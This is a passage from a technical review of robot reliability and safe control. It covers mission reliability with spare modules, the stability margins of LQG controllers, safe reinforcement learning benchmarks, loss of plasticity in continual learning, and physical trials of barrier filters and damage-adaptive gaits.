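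*Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu, 2005) compared ways of making a Mars mission reliable. In its example, two robots had to travel for six days with a 99.999 per cent chance that both would be working at the end. The drive unit had a mean time to failure of 50,000 hours, and the computer and power unit had one of 40,000 hours. Each ran for six hours a day, and the arm wasn't used during driving. Each robot had a 99.973 per cent chance of surviving a day, which gave the pair a 99.676 per cent chance of completing the trip, well short of the target.

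To reach the target with better parts alone, both units would need a mean time to failure of 13.8 million hours, about 300 times longer, which Stancliff and colleagues judged infeasible. Sending a third robot with the original parts raised the probability to 0.999992, and sending two robots that could repair each other, with one spare module, raised it to 0.999994. The spare module was also much lighter than a robot, which they thought would cost about \$100 million to transport.

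Their model favours repair by assuming that the single spare fits any part of the robot, which no real module does, and that if two robots break down at once, the second repair is free. Stancliff and colleagues expected spare modules to remain better than spare robots after correcting for the first assumption, but they had not yet done the calculation.

Whether failures are independent matters more for long deployments. The target allows one failed mission in 100,000. If a dust storm or a shared software fault had even one chance in 10,000 of disabling every robot, no number of spares would meet the target. Spares help most against random breakdowns of individual parts and less against unanticipated hazards, which tend to affect identical robots in the same way.

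When one robot in a team fails, the others take over its tasks, which makes them more likely to fail too, as Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu point out in *Planning to fail*, a paper on dividing tasks among robots. In *Reliability Impact on Planetary Robotic Missions*, Asikin and Dolan (2010) simulated missions with a fixed budget and found that the team size most likely to succeed was smaller for exploration than for construction.

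In the 2006 journal version of *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams*, Stancliff and his co-authors found that using cheaper, less reliable parts with spares could significantly reduce the cost of a mission. In *Planning to Fail*, Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu (2007) argue that each mission has a best range of reliability, and that going above or below it wastes money. Their example was the Mars Exploration Rovers, which NASA designed to last 90 days and which were still working after three years. In his thesis, also called *Planning to Fail* (Stancliff, 2009), Stancliff proposed building robots to be "just reliable enough" for the mission.

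This is a strong objection to making survival the first priority on every machine, but it has less force when an owner can't say in advance how long the mission will be. A rover that outlives its mission keeps producing science, so whether its extra reliability was wasteful depends on the value of that science as well as the cost of the parts. The objection also concerns spending on hardware, and holding more battery charge in reserve requires no new parts. A larger reserve reduces the work the machine can do each day, but the designer can shrink it later if it proves excessive.

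### Optimal controllers without a margin

A result from 1978 shows that treating survival as one more quantity in the objective leaves something out. That treatment seems reasonable if the fast robot is better for a month and the careful one for three years, and if cheap robots need less protection than expensive ones. Egerstedt's case for putting survivability before optimality would then be a case for a better objective.

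The result concerns linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a standard method for controlling a machine from noisy measurements. The designer assumes linear equations of motion and bell-curve noise, and minimises the average of a quadratic penalty on the state and the control effort. The optimal controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from the measurements and a fixed set of gains to turn the estimate into a command.

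If the controller could measure the whole state exactly, it would need only the gains. Engineers knew that such a controller, called a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), is guaranteed to keep the machine stable if the actuators respond with any strength above half that in the model. The control theorist John Doyle proved by counterexample that the full LQG controller has no guaranteed stability margin.

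His example has two state variables, one command and one measurement. Let $m$ be the actuator's true strength divided by its modelled strength, so that $m=1$ if the model is right. The machine can be stable only if

$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df}\ <\ m\ <\ 1+\frac{1}{df},\qquad f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\quad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

where $q$ is the weight on keeping the state small and $\sigma$ is the assumed strength of the disturbances. With $q=\sigma=60$, both $f$ and $d$ are 10, so an actuator just 1 per cent stronger than the model makes the machine unstable. As $q$ and $\sigma$ grow, the permitted range shrinks towards nothing. Engineers had often raised these two settings in the belief that it would make a controller less sensitive to errors.

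*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives an example with a controller that acts ten times a second. The optimal controller tolerates an actuator strength between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the modelled value, so an actuator just 0.1% stronger than modelled is outside the range.

The controller is fragile because the LQG cost averages over the noise in the model but gives no weight to the possibility that the model is wrong. A better objective wouldn't solve this if the designer still assumed the model was correct. The LQG cost already grows without limit if the machine goes out of control, so it penalises that outcome as heavily as any objective could.

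A defender of optimality can reply that the designer should have included that possibility too. If the designer gives any probability to an actuator 2 per cent stronger than the nominal one, the fragile controller's expected loss becomes infinite and the optimisation rules it out. Robust control methods developed after Doyle's result do something similar by designing for the worst error in a stated set. This reply is correct in principle, but it again requires the designer to list in advance everything that matters in an unmapped place, which a guaranteed margin does not.

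Doyle's counterexample doesn't show how common such fragility is. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that an LQG controller built from an estimated model keeps the machine stable if the model's errors are small enough, and that the loss in performance then grows only with the square of the error. Both results hold because how small the errors must be depends on the machine. Many machines may tolerate errors that engineers can easily stay within, but the designer has to check each one.

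Collecting more data helps least in the worst cases. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) derive a lower bound on the performance lost by any method that learns a fixed linear controller from recorded data. The bound depends on how sensitive the best controller is to the unknown quantities and on how much the data reveal about them. Variants of Doyle's example need a great deal of data. The bound doesn't cover controllers that keep adapting after deployment, so it doesn't show how much a robot could gain by continuing to learn in the field.

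Adding a safety constraint doesn't restore the margin either. *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (2026) finds the optimal linear controller subject to a set of barrier conditions. The usual LQR margins appear not to carry over to it, because the constraint leaves the controller fewer ways to act on the machine. The paper therefore designs a separate controller that satisfies the barrier conditions and has certified margins. If a robot must stay inside its safe set when the model is slightly wrong, the designer has to make that an explicit requirement, whether or not the controller is optimal.

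## Simulation experiments on the cost of constraints and the value of adaptation

The calculations in the previous section used assumed numbers, such as 1.3 plots a day for the fast robot and 1 for the careful one. Researchers can measure such a difference in simulation by training one agent with a constraint and another on the same task without it, then comparing their rewards. The difference depends on the learning algorithm as well as the constraint, so interpreting it takes some work.

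### Safety Gym

Most of these comparisons follow the pattern of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated worlds for testing reinforcement learning under constraints. Ray, Achiam and Amodei described its design and first results in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

A robot has to reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box. The robots are Point, a simple one that turns and slides, Car, which has two driven wheels, and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each has to avoid things such as danger zones marked on the floor, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator rearranges these at the start of each episode, so the robot can't memorise a route.

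The robot earns reward for progress on the task, and each time step in which it acts unsafely adds 1 to a separate cost. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the average cost per episode is limited to 25, so the robot may act unsafely for an average of 2.5 per cent of the time.

The unconstrained learner is PPO, which receives no information about the cost. Ray and colleagues express every other method's reward as a share of PPO's. They measure safety similarly, dividing each method's cost above the limit by PPO's. TRPO, the other basic algorithm in the comparison, uses a trust region like CPO's.

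| Method | Reward, all 18 tasks | Reward, fewer hazards | Reward, many hazards | Excess cost, all 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 24% | 35% | 13% | 2.6% |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 33% | 51% | 15% | 1.8% |
| CPO | 78% | 95% | 62% | 59% |

The Lagrangian methods roughly kept to the limit but gave up between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward by breaking the limit on almost every task. Ray and colleagues attribute these violations to approximations in CPO's updates. They note that their findings contradict the original CPO paper, which Joshua Achiam also co-wrote and which used tasks that now seem easier.

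These losses are too large to come from avoiding hazards alone. With Doggo, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty earned nothing and the TRPO version earned 5 per cent, while on the same kinds of task with Point the TRPO version kept 57 per cent. Avoiding hazards wouldn't by itself reduce a legged robot's reward by that much more. The penalties probably stopped Doggo from learning to walk well, because it had to learn to walk and to avoid hazards at the same time. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand, ran three random seeds per task, and warn that the figures aren't the best each algorithm could achieve.

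Over the whole of training, the Lagrangian methods took unsafe steps at about a quarter of PPO's rate. Methods like these, which don't store past experience, can't reduce the rate much further because they have to keep having accidents to learn from them.

### Later comparisons

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark with more robots and tasks, and tested 16 algorithms. Some of the new tasks reward a simulated animal or humanoid for moving forward but limit its speed. On the six speed-limited tasks for single robots, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty had 98 per cent less cost than plain PPO and 45 per cent less reward. Part of that loss in reward is built into the tasks, which reward speed but also limit it.

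All eight constrained methods in the main comparison stayed within the cost limit on average across these six tasks, but some individual results exceeded it. TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty averaged just under the limit but reached 2.4 times the limit on the humanoid task.

Navigation among obstacles was harder. Each of the eight methods exceeded the limit on at least 6 of the 20 navigation tasks, and two exceeded it on 13. PPO with a Lagrangian penalty exceeded it on the fewest, 6, and kept an average of 36 per cent of plain PPO's reward. TRPO with the same penalty kept 64 per cent but exceeded the limit on 12 tasks. On a task where a simulated racing car has to press buttons, all eight methods broke the limit even though none earned more than 2 per cent of plain PPO's reward.

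The Lagrangian version of PPO had similar results in *CRAX* (2026), a faster simulator with three levels of difficulty. It was the only method that met every cost limit on the two harder levels. The strongest methods overall were P3O, a penalty-based variant of PPO, and FOCOPS, the first-order method developed to avoid CPO's approximation errors. But FOCOPS was one of the two methods with 13 breaches in Ji and colleagues' navigation tests. A designer therefore can't rely on one benchmark's ranking to choose an algorithm that will keep to the limit elsewhere.

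All these scores use the average cost per episode, so a robot that enters 25 hazards for one step each gets the same score as one that stays in a single hazard for 25 steps. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes also measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, which would distinguish the two robots.

### How much of the loss is necessary

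Let $R_{\text{free}}$ be the reward of the best possible policy, $R_{\text{safe}}$ the reward of the best policy that meets the constraint, and $R_{\text{method}}$ the reward that a particular method achieves. Then

$$R_{\text{free}}-R_{\text{method}}=(R_{\text{free}}-R_{\text{safe}})+(R_{\text{safe}}-R_{\text{method}})$$

The first bracket is the performance loss that the constraint makes unavoidable. The second is the additional loss from enforcing the constraint inefficiently, which a better method could recover.

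With no reserve, the robot on the line could walk 500 metres out and return to its dock with an empty battery. The 10 per cent reserve reduces this to 450 metres, and only a smaller reserve can recover those 50 metres. The stricter barrier setting turned the robot round at about 381 metres, which wasted another 69. More than half of the lost range therefore came from the way the filter enforced the reserve.

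Nobody knows the best possible reward in the benchmarks, with or without the constraint, and plain PPO's reward is a poor estimate of the best unconstrained reward. In Ji and colleagues' results on a task where the Point robot pushes a box, one constrained method stayed within the limit and earned 5.3 times as much reward as PPO. A constraint only removes policies from consideration, so the best safe policy can't beat the best unconstrained one, and PPO must have learned this task badly.

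Some of the lost reward still seems to have been avoidable. On the six speed-limited tasks, the Lagrangian version of PPO earned an average of 55 per cent of plain PPO's reward, while the best method that met the limit on each task averaged 65 per cent. The 65 per cent is a little too high, because some of the best methods were probably lucky, but roughly ten of the 45 percentage points that the Lagrangian version lost don't seem to be due to the constraint.

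Programming details can matter even more. A humanoid trained using PPO with a Lagrangian penalty earned 72 per cent of the unconstrained reward in Ji and colleagues' code, but 7 per cent in an older implementation. Both versions met the limit.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) compares methods at nearly equal levels of safety, which makes unnecessary losses of reward easier to see. Its agents must infer the constraints from an expert's behaviour. On one task, two older methods cut the constraint cost by 91 per cent and kept 14 and 20 per cent of the baseline reward, while the paper's own method was about as safe and kept 46 per cent.

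### Constraining only motion towards the boundary

*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found waste of this kind in ATACOM, a safety layer between a learned policy and the motors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) describes the layer and its use on a real robot that plays air hockey. Like a barrier filter, ATACOM needs a model of the robot and a formula for each constraint. It uses a few matrix operations to turn any command into one that satisfies the constraints, instead of solving an optimisation problem at every step.

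ATACOM does this by shrinking the part of a command that points across a boundary and leaving the part that runs along it. For one constraint on motion along a line, ignoring any drift, the layer multiplies the commanded velocity by

$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{1+A^2}},\qquad A=e^{\beta\mu}-1$$

where $\mu$ is the distance left to the boundary and $\beta$ is a setting that controls how soon the layer takes effect. Far from the boundary the factor is close to 1. When $\beta\mu=0.1$ it is about 0.1, so a command to approach a ditch at 1 metre a second moves the robot at 10 centimetres a second.

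The factor also applies to commands to move away, so a robot next to the ditch that tries to back off at 1 metre a second moves at only 10 centimetres a second. It therefore spends much longer near the ditch than it needs to, and during training it collects a lot of experience there and little elsewhere.

At each step, the new version, ATACOM-DC, cancels the robot's natural drift towards any boundary and calculates, for each constraint, whether the policy's proposed action would bring the robot closer to it. It then applies the layer only for the constraints that the robot would approach. If the model is exact, the guarantee is the same as before, because the change affects only actions that were already safe. The barrier filter described earlier does not have this defect.

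Magliano and colleagues tested the change in three simulated settings. A KUKA industrial arm had to hit an air hockey puck into a goal without exceeding its joint limits or striking the table. A simpler three-joint arm had to do the same in two dimensions, with the policy commanding either velocity or acceleration. A drone had to follow a target around a figure of eight with a large cylinder in the middle. They compared ATACOM-DC with the original layer, a version that learns the constraints from data (D-ATACOM), and soft actor-critic (SAC), an unconstrained learner. They ran each experiment with 15 random seeds.

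Compared with the original layer, ATACOM-DC learned faster in all three settings and generally performed better by the end. Violations were near zero for both and usually no higher with ATACOM-DC, except early in training. The gain was largest with the KUKA arm, which hit the puck faster and scored more often. Its faster motion caused some small violations because the model left out motor torques and the low-level controller. For D-ATACOM, the change helped when the flat arm took velocity commands but made no clear difference when it took acceleration commands.

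The comparison with SAC tests how much performance loss is unavoidable if the agent is to stay safe. On the drone task and with the acceleration-controlled arm, SAC performed somewhat better by breaking the constraints, so safety did reduce performance there, but only slightly. With velocity commands, the best policy appears to have been safe anyway. On the KUKA task, SAC couldn't learn at all without information about the constraints, so constraints can also help a learner by ruling out much useless behaviour.

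Widening the margin around a boundary, by lowering $\beta$, slows an agent less if the layer ignores motion away from the boundary. In tests with five seeds per setting, ATACOM-DC worked with wider margins without performing worse. An owner who wants a cautious robot may therefore lose much less performance than older results suggest. Magliano and colleagues ran all these tests in simulation, with constraints that mostly came from exact formulas, so the tests don't measure how much performance a cautious robot would lose in a bog.

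### Changing the conditions after training

Most of these experiments test the same robot on the same floor as in training. Safety Gym moves the obstacles, but it doesn't make the floor slippery or the robot heavier. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym*, a simulator that can change the robot's mass or other inertial properties and disturb its commands and sensor readings. It can also repeat the same disturbance for every controller, so that the comparison is fair.

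Engineers usually prepare a policy for such changes by randomly varying the simulated conditions during training, as Mestres and colleagues did. This method, called domain randomisation, makes a policy more robust but can reduce performance when conditions haven't changed.

Suppose the forest robot can measure 10 trees a day on dry ground with a fast gait, but only 2 on wet leaves because it slips. With a careful gait it measures 7 on dry ground and 6 on wet leaves. If it trains only on dry ground, it learns the fast gait, and its output falls by 80 per cent on wet leaves. If it trains equally on both, it learns the careful gait, which averages 6.5 trees a day across the two conditions, compared with 6 for the fast gait, but measures three fewer trees on every dry day.

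The careful gait measures more trees only if at least 43 per cent of days at the site are wet. An engineer who randomises over a much wider range of conditions than the robot will meet gives up performance to prepare it for weather it won't encounter. The robust barrier for headwinds had the same drawback.

A robot that can detect wet ground avoids most of this loss in performance, because it can use the fast gait on dry days and the careful one on wet days. Robustness reduces performance largely because the robot uses one behaviour in conditions that call for different ones. Better sensing helps only with changes the engineers included in training, though, and the robot has to learn something new to handle others.

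*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a talk on ATACOM, gives an example of how much learning on site can improve performance. An air hockey policy succeeded 86 per cent of the time in simulation, but 12 per cent when engineers moved it unchanged to a real robot. After 3,000 more episodes on that robot, which took about 24 hours with a second robot arm resetting the table, it succeeded 71 per cent of the time.

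### Learners that lose the ability to learn

Adapting in this way requires an agent that can still learn after months of work. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that standard neural networks gradually lose this ability, called plasticity. Forgetting is a separate problem, in which a network does badly on tasks it learned earlier.

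The main robot experiment used a simulated ant with eight motorised joints, which earned reward for moving forward. Every 2 million steps, the friction of the floor changed to a new value between 0.02 (slicker than ice) and 2 (very grippy), and the ant had to learn to walk again. The results are averages over 100 runs.

Standard PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. With better settings for its optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, it did much better but still declined after the first few changes. For agents with the remedies described below, performance dropped at each change and then recovered. The size of each drop reflects how robust the current gait was, and the recovery shows how adaptable the agent was, so an agent can adapt well even if its gait is not robust.

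PPO also collapsed when friction stayed constant. It improved for about 3 million steps and then deteriorated, and after 20 million it failed in every episode. Experiments of this kind typically stop at 3 million steps, so a researcher who then let the agent keep learning in a forest would have no warning of the collapse. A robot that learns from 50 decisions a second would reach 3 million steps in about 17 hours and 20 million in less than five days.

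Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside the networks that accompany the loss:

- Units stop responding. In the most common kind of network, a unit outputs zero whenever its weighted inputs add up to less than zero. If that happens for every input, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero, and the learning algorithm leaves the unit as it is. In a long series of image tasks, up to a quarter of the units died this way. In the ant experiment with constant friction, most of them became dormant.
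- The weights keep growing, which tends to make learning slower and less stable.
- The remaining units become alike, so the network has fewer distinct features from which to build a new solution.

The optimiser can make things worse. Adam, the usual choice in reinforcement learning, divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. By default, the average in the denominator responds 100 times more slowly. If a large gradient appears after a long quiet period, the numerator rises to 0.1 times the gradient's size, while the denominator reaches only $\sqrt{0.001}\approx0.03$ times. The first update is then about three times the normal step, and it damages what the network has learned. If both averages respond at the same speed, as in the tuned version of PPO, the first update is about a tenth of the normal step.

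#### Keeping some units fresh

The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces the least useful units with new random ones. It measures the usefulness $U_i$ of unit $i$ with a running average:

$$U_i\ \leftarrow\ 0.99\,U_i+0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k|w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer. A unit scores low if its output is usually near zero or its outgoing weights are small. Each replacement gets fresh random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it has no effect on what the robot does. The algorithm protects it from replacement for a fixed number of updates, since a new unit starts with the lowest score.

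In the ant experiments, the algorithm replaced one mature unit in 10,000 at each update, or about one unit every 39 updates in a layer of 256. Together with a small penalty on large weights, this replacement removed most or all of the loss of plasticity under changing friction, and under constant friction the ant was still improving after 50 million steps.

A large penalty on weights also prevented the collapse in the ant, but it kept the weights so small that the agent learned only a mediocre gait. On a simulated two-legged walker, the penalty alone didn't fully prevent the decline. ReDo, a related method that replaces units, did worse on the ant than the weight penalty alone, though Dohare and colleagues describe that comparison as preliminary.

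Continual backpropagation measures a unit's usefulness with a rule of thumb that considers only current data, so over the summer it could replace a unit that matters only in winter. The ant's results were also sensitive to the replacement rate. None of these experiments had a safety limit, so they don't show whether an agent that keeps replacing parts of its network would keep satisfying one.

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already found a similar decline in DQN and Rainbow, two algorithms that learn the value of each action. Making the units respond to both positive and negative inputs reduced the decline, but the agents still couldn't make good use of what they had learned earlier.

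Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, argue that a long-lived agent needs stability and plasticity, along with memory, planning and several other abilities. They list ten desirable properties and know of no published test in which one agent had all of them. They also point out that an agent can look stable because it has stopped learning. Designers of deployed systems usually accept this loss of learning and freeze the network. Freezing prevents the kind of collapse seen in the ant's policy, but it also prevents the agent from learning to walk on a new surface.

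Meinert and colleagues point out that researchers often choose an algorithm's settings by running it through a complete lifetime several times and keeping the best ones. Dohare and colleagues did this for their image experiments, selecting settings by average accuracy over 5,000 tasks. This is a problem for the remedies too, because the owner of a single robot can't repeat its year in the forest to find the right replacement rate.

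### What the simulators leave out

An episode in Safety Gym lasts 1,000 steps, and then the robot starts again undamaged in a new layout. Meinert and colleagues note that resets can refill an agent's resources, undo its changes to the world and rescue it from bad situations. These effects make a simulated learner look better suited to long deployments than it is. For example, a robot that drains its battery just before a reset never learns to avoid doing so.

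Resets also make the cost limit look safer than it would be outside the simulation. The danger zones in Safety Gym are circles on the floor, and a robot that enters one incurs a cost of 1 and drives out again. In a real deployment, an unsafe step might instead have a one in a thousand chance of destroying the robot. At that rate, an agent that stayed within the limit but used its full allowance of 25 unsafe steps per episode would have about an 8 per cent chance of lasting 100 episodes.

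*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds survival into the learning problem through a constraint that applies at each step instead of a budget for the whole episode. On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, its methods had much lower safety costs than an unconstrained learner and kept rewards competitive. However, the tasks included only hazards that the benchmark's designers had programmed.

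The experiments also leave out wear. Dohare and colleagues changed the friction abruptly, but the simulated ant's joints did not wear. After 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode, yet it began each episode back in its starting position with undamaged legs.

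## Trials on physical robots

Trials on physical robots include some conditions that the simulators leave out, such as slipping wheels and delayed commands, but most trials last only minutes or hours.

### Robots that recharge themselves

The main physical trial in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks* used seven small wheeled robots on the Robotarium, a testbed at Georgia Tech. They had to monitor a floor of 4.5 by 3.5 metres, with wireless charging stations along one edge. The nominal controller spread the robots out by moving each one towards the centre of the area closer to it than to any other robot. The energy filter changed the controller's commands only as much as the battery limits required.

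The researchers scored the robots' positions with a coverage cost:

$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{7}\int_{V_i}\|q-x_i\|^2\,dq$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of robot $i$, and $V_i$ is the patch of floor closer to that robot than to any other. The cost is low when every point $q$ has a robot nearby.

The robots had real batteries, and the measured charge of all seven stayed between the minimum and the full level. The graph marks these two limits but gives no numbers, so it doesn't show how much reserve the minimum represented. The run was also short. Notomista's thesis plots its coverage cost over about 1,700 seconds, or 28 minutes.

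Coverage improved whenever no robot had to charge and the whole team could follow the nominal controller. Robots with unlimited energy would have settled into a fixed arrangement with a low value of the cost function. The researchers plot both cases but don't quantify the difference, and it isn't clear whether the unlimited-energy curve came from physical robots or a simulation.

When robots spread out evenly, the cost is inversely proportional to their number, so removing two of the seven would raise it by roughly 40 per cent. The increase while two robots charged was probably smaller, because a robot on a charger still covers the floor around it.

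In a longer test, the researchers compared the filter's energy model with 24 hours of light and battery measurements from a solar-powered robot. The model reproduced the shape of the charging and discharging curves, but a single day of data can't show how those curves change as a battery ages.

Notomista and Egerstedt tested their "do nothing" controller on six robots with simulated batteries. The Robotarium limits the length of each experiment, so they made the batteries drain fast enough for every robot to charge twice. Two more robots served as moving obstacles. Each of the six had its own charger and kept a reserve of charge that grew with the square of its distance from the charger. The simulated charge never fell below the minimum, and the robots fell behind on coverage when they had to charge or avoid collisions.

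This trial tested whether real wheeled robots could carry out the commands, but a robot could still have driven home after its simulated battery ran out. The trial shows that the robots could satisfy energy and obstacle constraints together. It doesn't show how much coverage they lost as a result, because there was no comparison run without the constraints.

### Half as many crossings and no collisions

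Emam and his co-authors measured how much a constraint reduces performance by running the same task with an ordinary barrier function and with their robust one. The robots start in a circle, and each drives to the opposite side, so all their paths cross in the middle. They then repeat the crossing.

In 2019, Emam and colleagues ran this test with 22 robots. With the ordinary barrier, the centres of at least two robots were less than one robot's diameter (12 centimetres) apart for a total of 138 seconds. With the robust barrier, this never happened. The robust barrier allowed for each wheel turning up to 5 radians a second faster or slower than commanded, which is a fifth of its top speed. The paper doesn't give the length of either run, so the 138 seconds can't be converted into a collision rate.

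The 2021 test by Emam and colleagues is easier to interpret. It ran seven robots for 30 minutes with each barrier, and the robust barrier used errors estimated from earlier data.

| | Ordinary barrier | Robust barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings completed in 30 minutes | 82 | 42 |
| Average time per crossing | 22 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Collisions | repeated, the first after five crossings | none |

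The robust barrier halved the robots' output. Network delays may have caused some of this loss, since they probably explain why three of the 42 crossings took much longer than the rest. One run of each kind is not enough to separate the two effects. Forty-two crossings without a collision are also too few to show that collisions are very rare. Even if the crossings were independent tests, collisions could still occur in up to 7 per cent of crossings, at 95 per cent confidence.

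Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much work a collision ruins. If it ruins only the crossing where it happens, the ordinary barrier still completes more crossings safely unless nearly half end in collisions. But on the Robotarium, a collision meant rerunning the whole experiment.

### A filter for learned movements

The Robotarium's robots are simple machines on a flat floor. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) applies a barrier filter to learned policies for a seven-joint robot arm and a 19-joint humanoid.

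At each step, the filter chooses the joints' accelerations, because limits on position, speed and torque all become linear inequalities in the acceleration. For a joint's top speed $v_{\max}$, the condition is

$$a\ \le\ \lambda\,(v_{\max}-v)$$

where $a$ is the joint's acceleration, $v$ its current speed and $\lambda$ a setting. If the top speed is 2 radians a second, the joint is turning at 1.8 and $\lambda$ is 10 per second, it may accelerate at no more than 2 radians per second squared. Limits on position and on the distance between body parts need a second-level barrier like the one for the robot rolling towards a ditch.

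Muraccioli and colleagues tested two versions. The torque version stays as close as possible to the motor torques the policy outputs, and the acceleration version to the accelerations those torques would produce. Both estimate outside forces and modelling errors from the robot's motion and allow for them.

The arm, a Kinova Gen3, ran a publicly available reaching policy that had no safety training. When the researchers started it from an unfamiliar pose, the policy without the filter drove a joint past its limit and the arm shut itself down. With either version of the filter, the arm stayed within its limits.

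The humanoid, a Unitree H1, was harder to control. Its manufacturer's description of its mass was wrong by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of its weight, and the researchers could correct this only approximately. They ran the robot for about a minute in each mode and counted violations per second:

| Limit | Policy alone | Torque version | Acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
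| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Muraccioli and colleagues emphasise the 92 per cent fall in total violations, from 10.04 to 0.80. Nearly all of the fall comes from fewer torque violations. Capping each command at the motor's limit would also have prevented those, but the researchers tested that simpler method only in simulation. On joint speed, one version of the filter did slightly better than the policy alone and the other slightly worse. Over a minute, the difference between 1.05 and 0.80 is about 15 violations, which could easily be chance.

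The walking policy was trained under constraints, including torque limits. On the real robot, it still exceeded the torque limits about nine times a second, compared with three in simulation. This supports checking a learned policy's commands while it runs, whatever constraints it was trained under.

The filtered robot had no violations in simulation, where the model was almost exact, but the theory predicts some when the model is wrong. If errors change a joint's acceleration by at most $\bar\delta$, a joint that starts within its speed limit may exceed it by up to $\bar\delta/\lambda$. With $\lambda=10$ per second, an error of 2 radians per second squared allows an excess of up to 0.2 radians per second. The bound $\bar\delta$ is hard to know in advance for a foot hitting the ground, when the force estimate lags behind the real force.

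#### Three seconds before a fall

The researchers considered aggressive commands too risky for the real humanoid, so they tested them in simulation. They ran each controller 200 times from matching starting conditions, using a policy that had learned to walk with the ankles closer together. Each run ended after 60 seconds, or earlier if the robot fell or exceeded a safety limit by more than a small tolerance.

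The policy alone lasted a median of 2.59 seconds, and limiting its torque made no difference. With the filter, the median was 2.96 seconds for the acceleration version and 3.10 for the torque version. The improvement over the torque-limited baseline was statistically significant, but every filtered robot eventually fell over.

Most of the difference seems to come from the rule that ended an episode at a violation. When the researchers let unfiltered robots continue after violations, they lasted about as long as the filtered ones. The filter therefore kept the joints within their limits without making the robot fall sooner. It couldn't prevent the fall because none of its constraints concerned balance.

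On simulated uneven ground, each controller lasted a median of 10 to 11 seconds. The constraints sometimes conflicted there, leaving the filter with no solution. This happened about twice as often with the acceleration version as with the torque version. The robot then either damped its joints or went back to the torque-limited policy until a solution existed again. Neither fallback clearly affected survival.

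#### The claim of no measurable loss

Muraccioli and colleagues report "no measurable degradation" in normal use. They base this on a test in which the arm moved ten times between two targets 200 millimetres apart, stopping for five seconds at each. They compared each path with the policy's average path. With the filter, the arm strayed from that average about as much as it varied from one cycle to the next without the filter.

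The researchers found no significant difference, but with ten cycles they could easily have missed a small one. They therefore ran a second statistical test, which showed that any extra deviation was below 0.5 millimetres. This is good evidence that the filter doesn't disturb this movement.

The arm test shows little about how much constraints reduce performance, because the arm never came near a limit and the filter had nothing to correct. The test mainly checks that the software runs on time and that the model is accurate enough. A constraint reduces performance when the most productive movement would break it, as in the Robotarium crossings. The humanoid trials didn't measure this loss either. The researchers commanded the robot to stand in place, but it drifted, and they measured performance by survival time.

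### Damaged robots that find another way to walk

A filter keeps using the same policy, which may be useless if the robot breaks a leg. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) gave a six-legged robot a large repertoire of gaits and let it search for one that still worked after it was damaged.

The researchers prepared the repertoire in simulation, using an undamaged robot. They classified gaits by the share of time that each leg spends on the ground and kept the fastest gait they found of each type, about 13,000 in all. Some gaits hardly used a particular leg, so they weren't the best for an undamaged robot but may work very well for one that has lost that leg.

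After damage, the robot treats the simulated speeds as first guesses. It tries the most promising gait for a few seconds and measures its actual speed. It then corrects its predictions for similar gaits as well. After one trial, if measurement noise is ignored, the new prediction for gait $x$ is

$$\hat s(x)=s(x)+k(x,y)\,\big(m(y)-s(y)\big)$$

where $s$ is the simulated speed, $y$ is the gait it tried, $m(y)$ is the measured speed, and $k(x,y)$ is the similarity between the gaits, from 1 for identical to 0 for unrelated.

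Suppose the simulation predicted 0.32 metres a second for the first gait, but the damaged robot manages only 0.04, a shortfall of 0.28. For a gait with a similarity of 0.9 to the first and a simulated speed of 0.31, the predicted speed drops to about 0.06, so the robot doesn't try it. For a gait with a similarity of 0.1 and a simulated speed of 0.28, the prediction drops only to about 0.25, which makes it a good candidate for the next trial. The robot also gives some preference to gaits whose speed is uncertain. It stops when it has measured a speed of at least 90 per cent of the best remaining prediction.

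Cully and colleagues tested the robot with one leg shortened by half, one leg without power, one leg missing, two legs missing, and a makeshift repair to one leg. Across these conditions, the robot typically needed about eight trials and a little over a minute to find a gait. The gaits it found had median speeds of 0.17 to 0.30 metres a second, compared with 0.32 for the same method on the undamaged robot. The speed of a standard hand-designed gait fell from 0.24 to 0.12 or less, and to about 0.04 in most cases.

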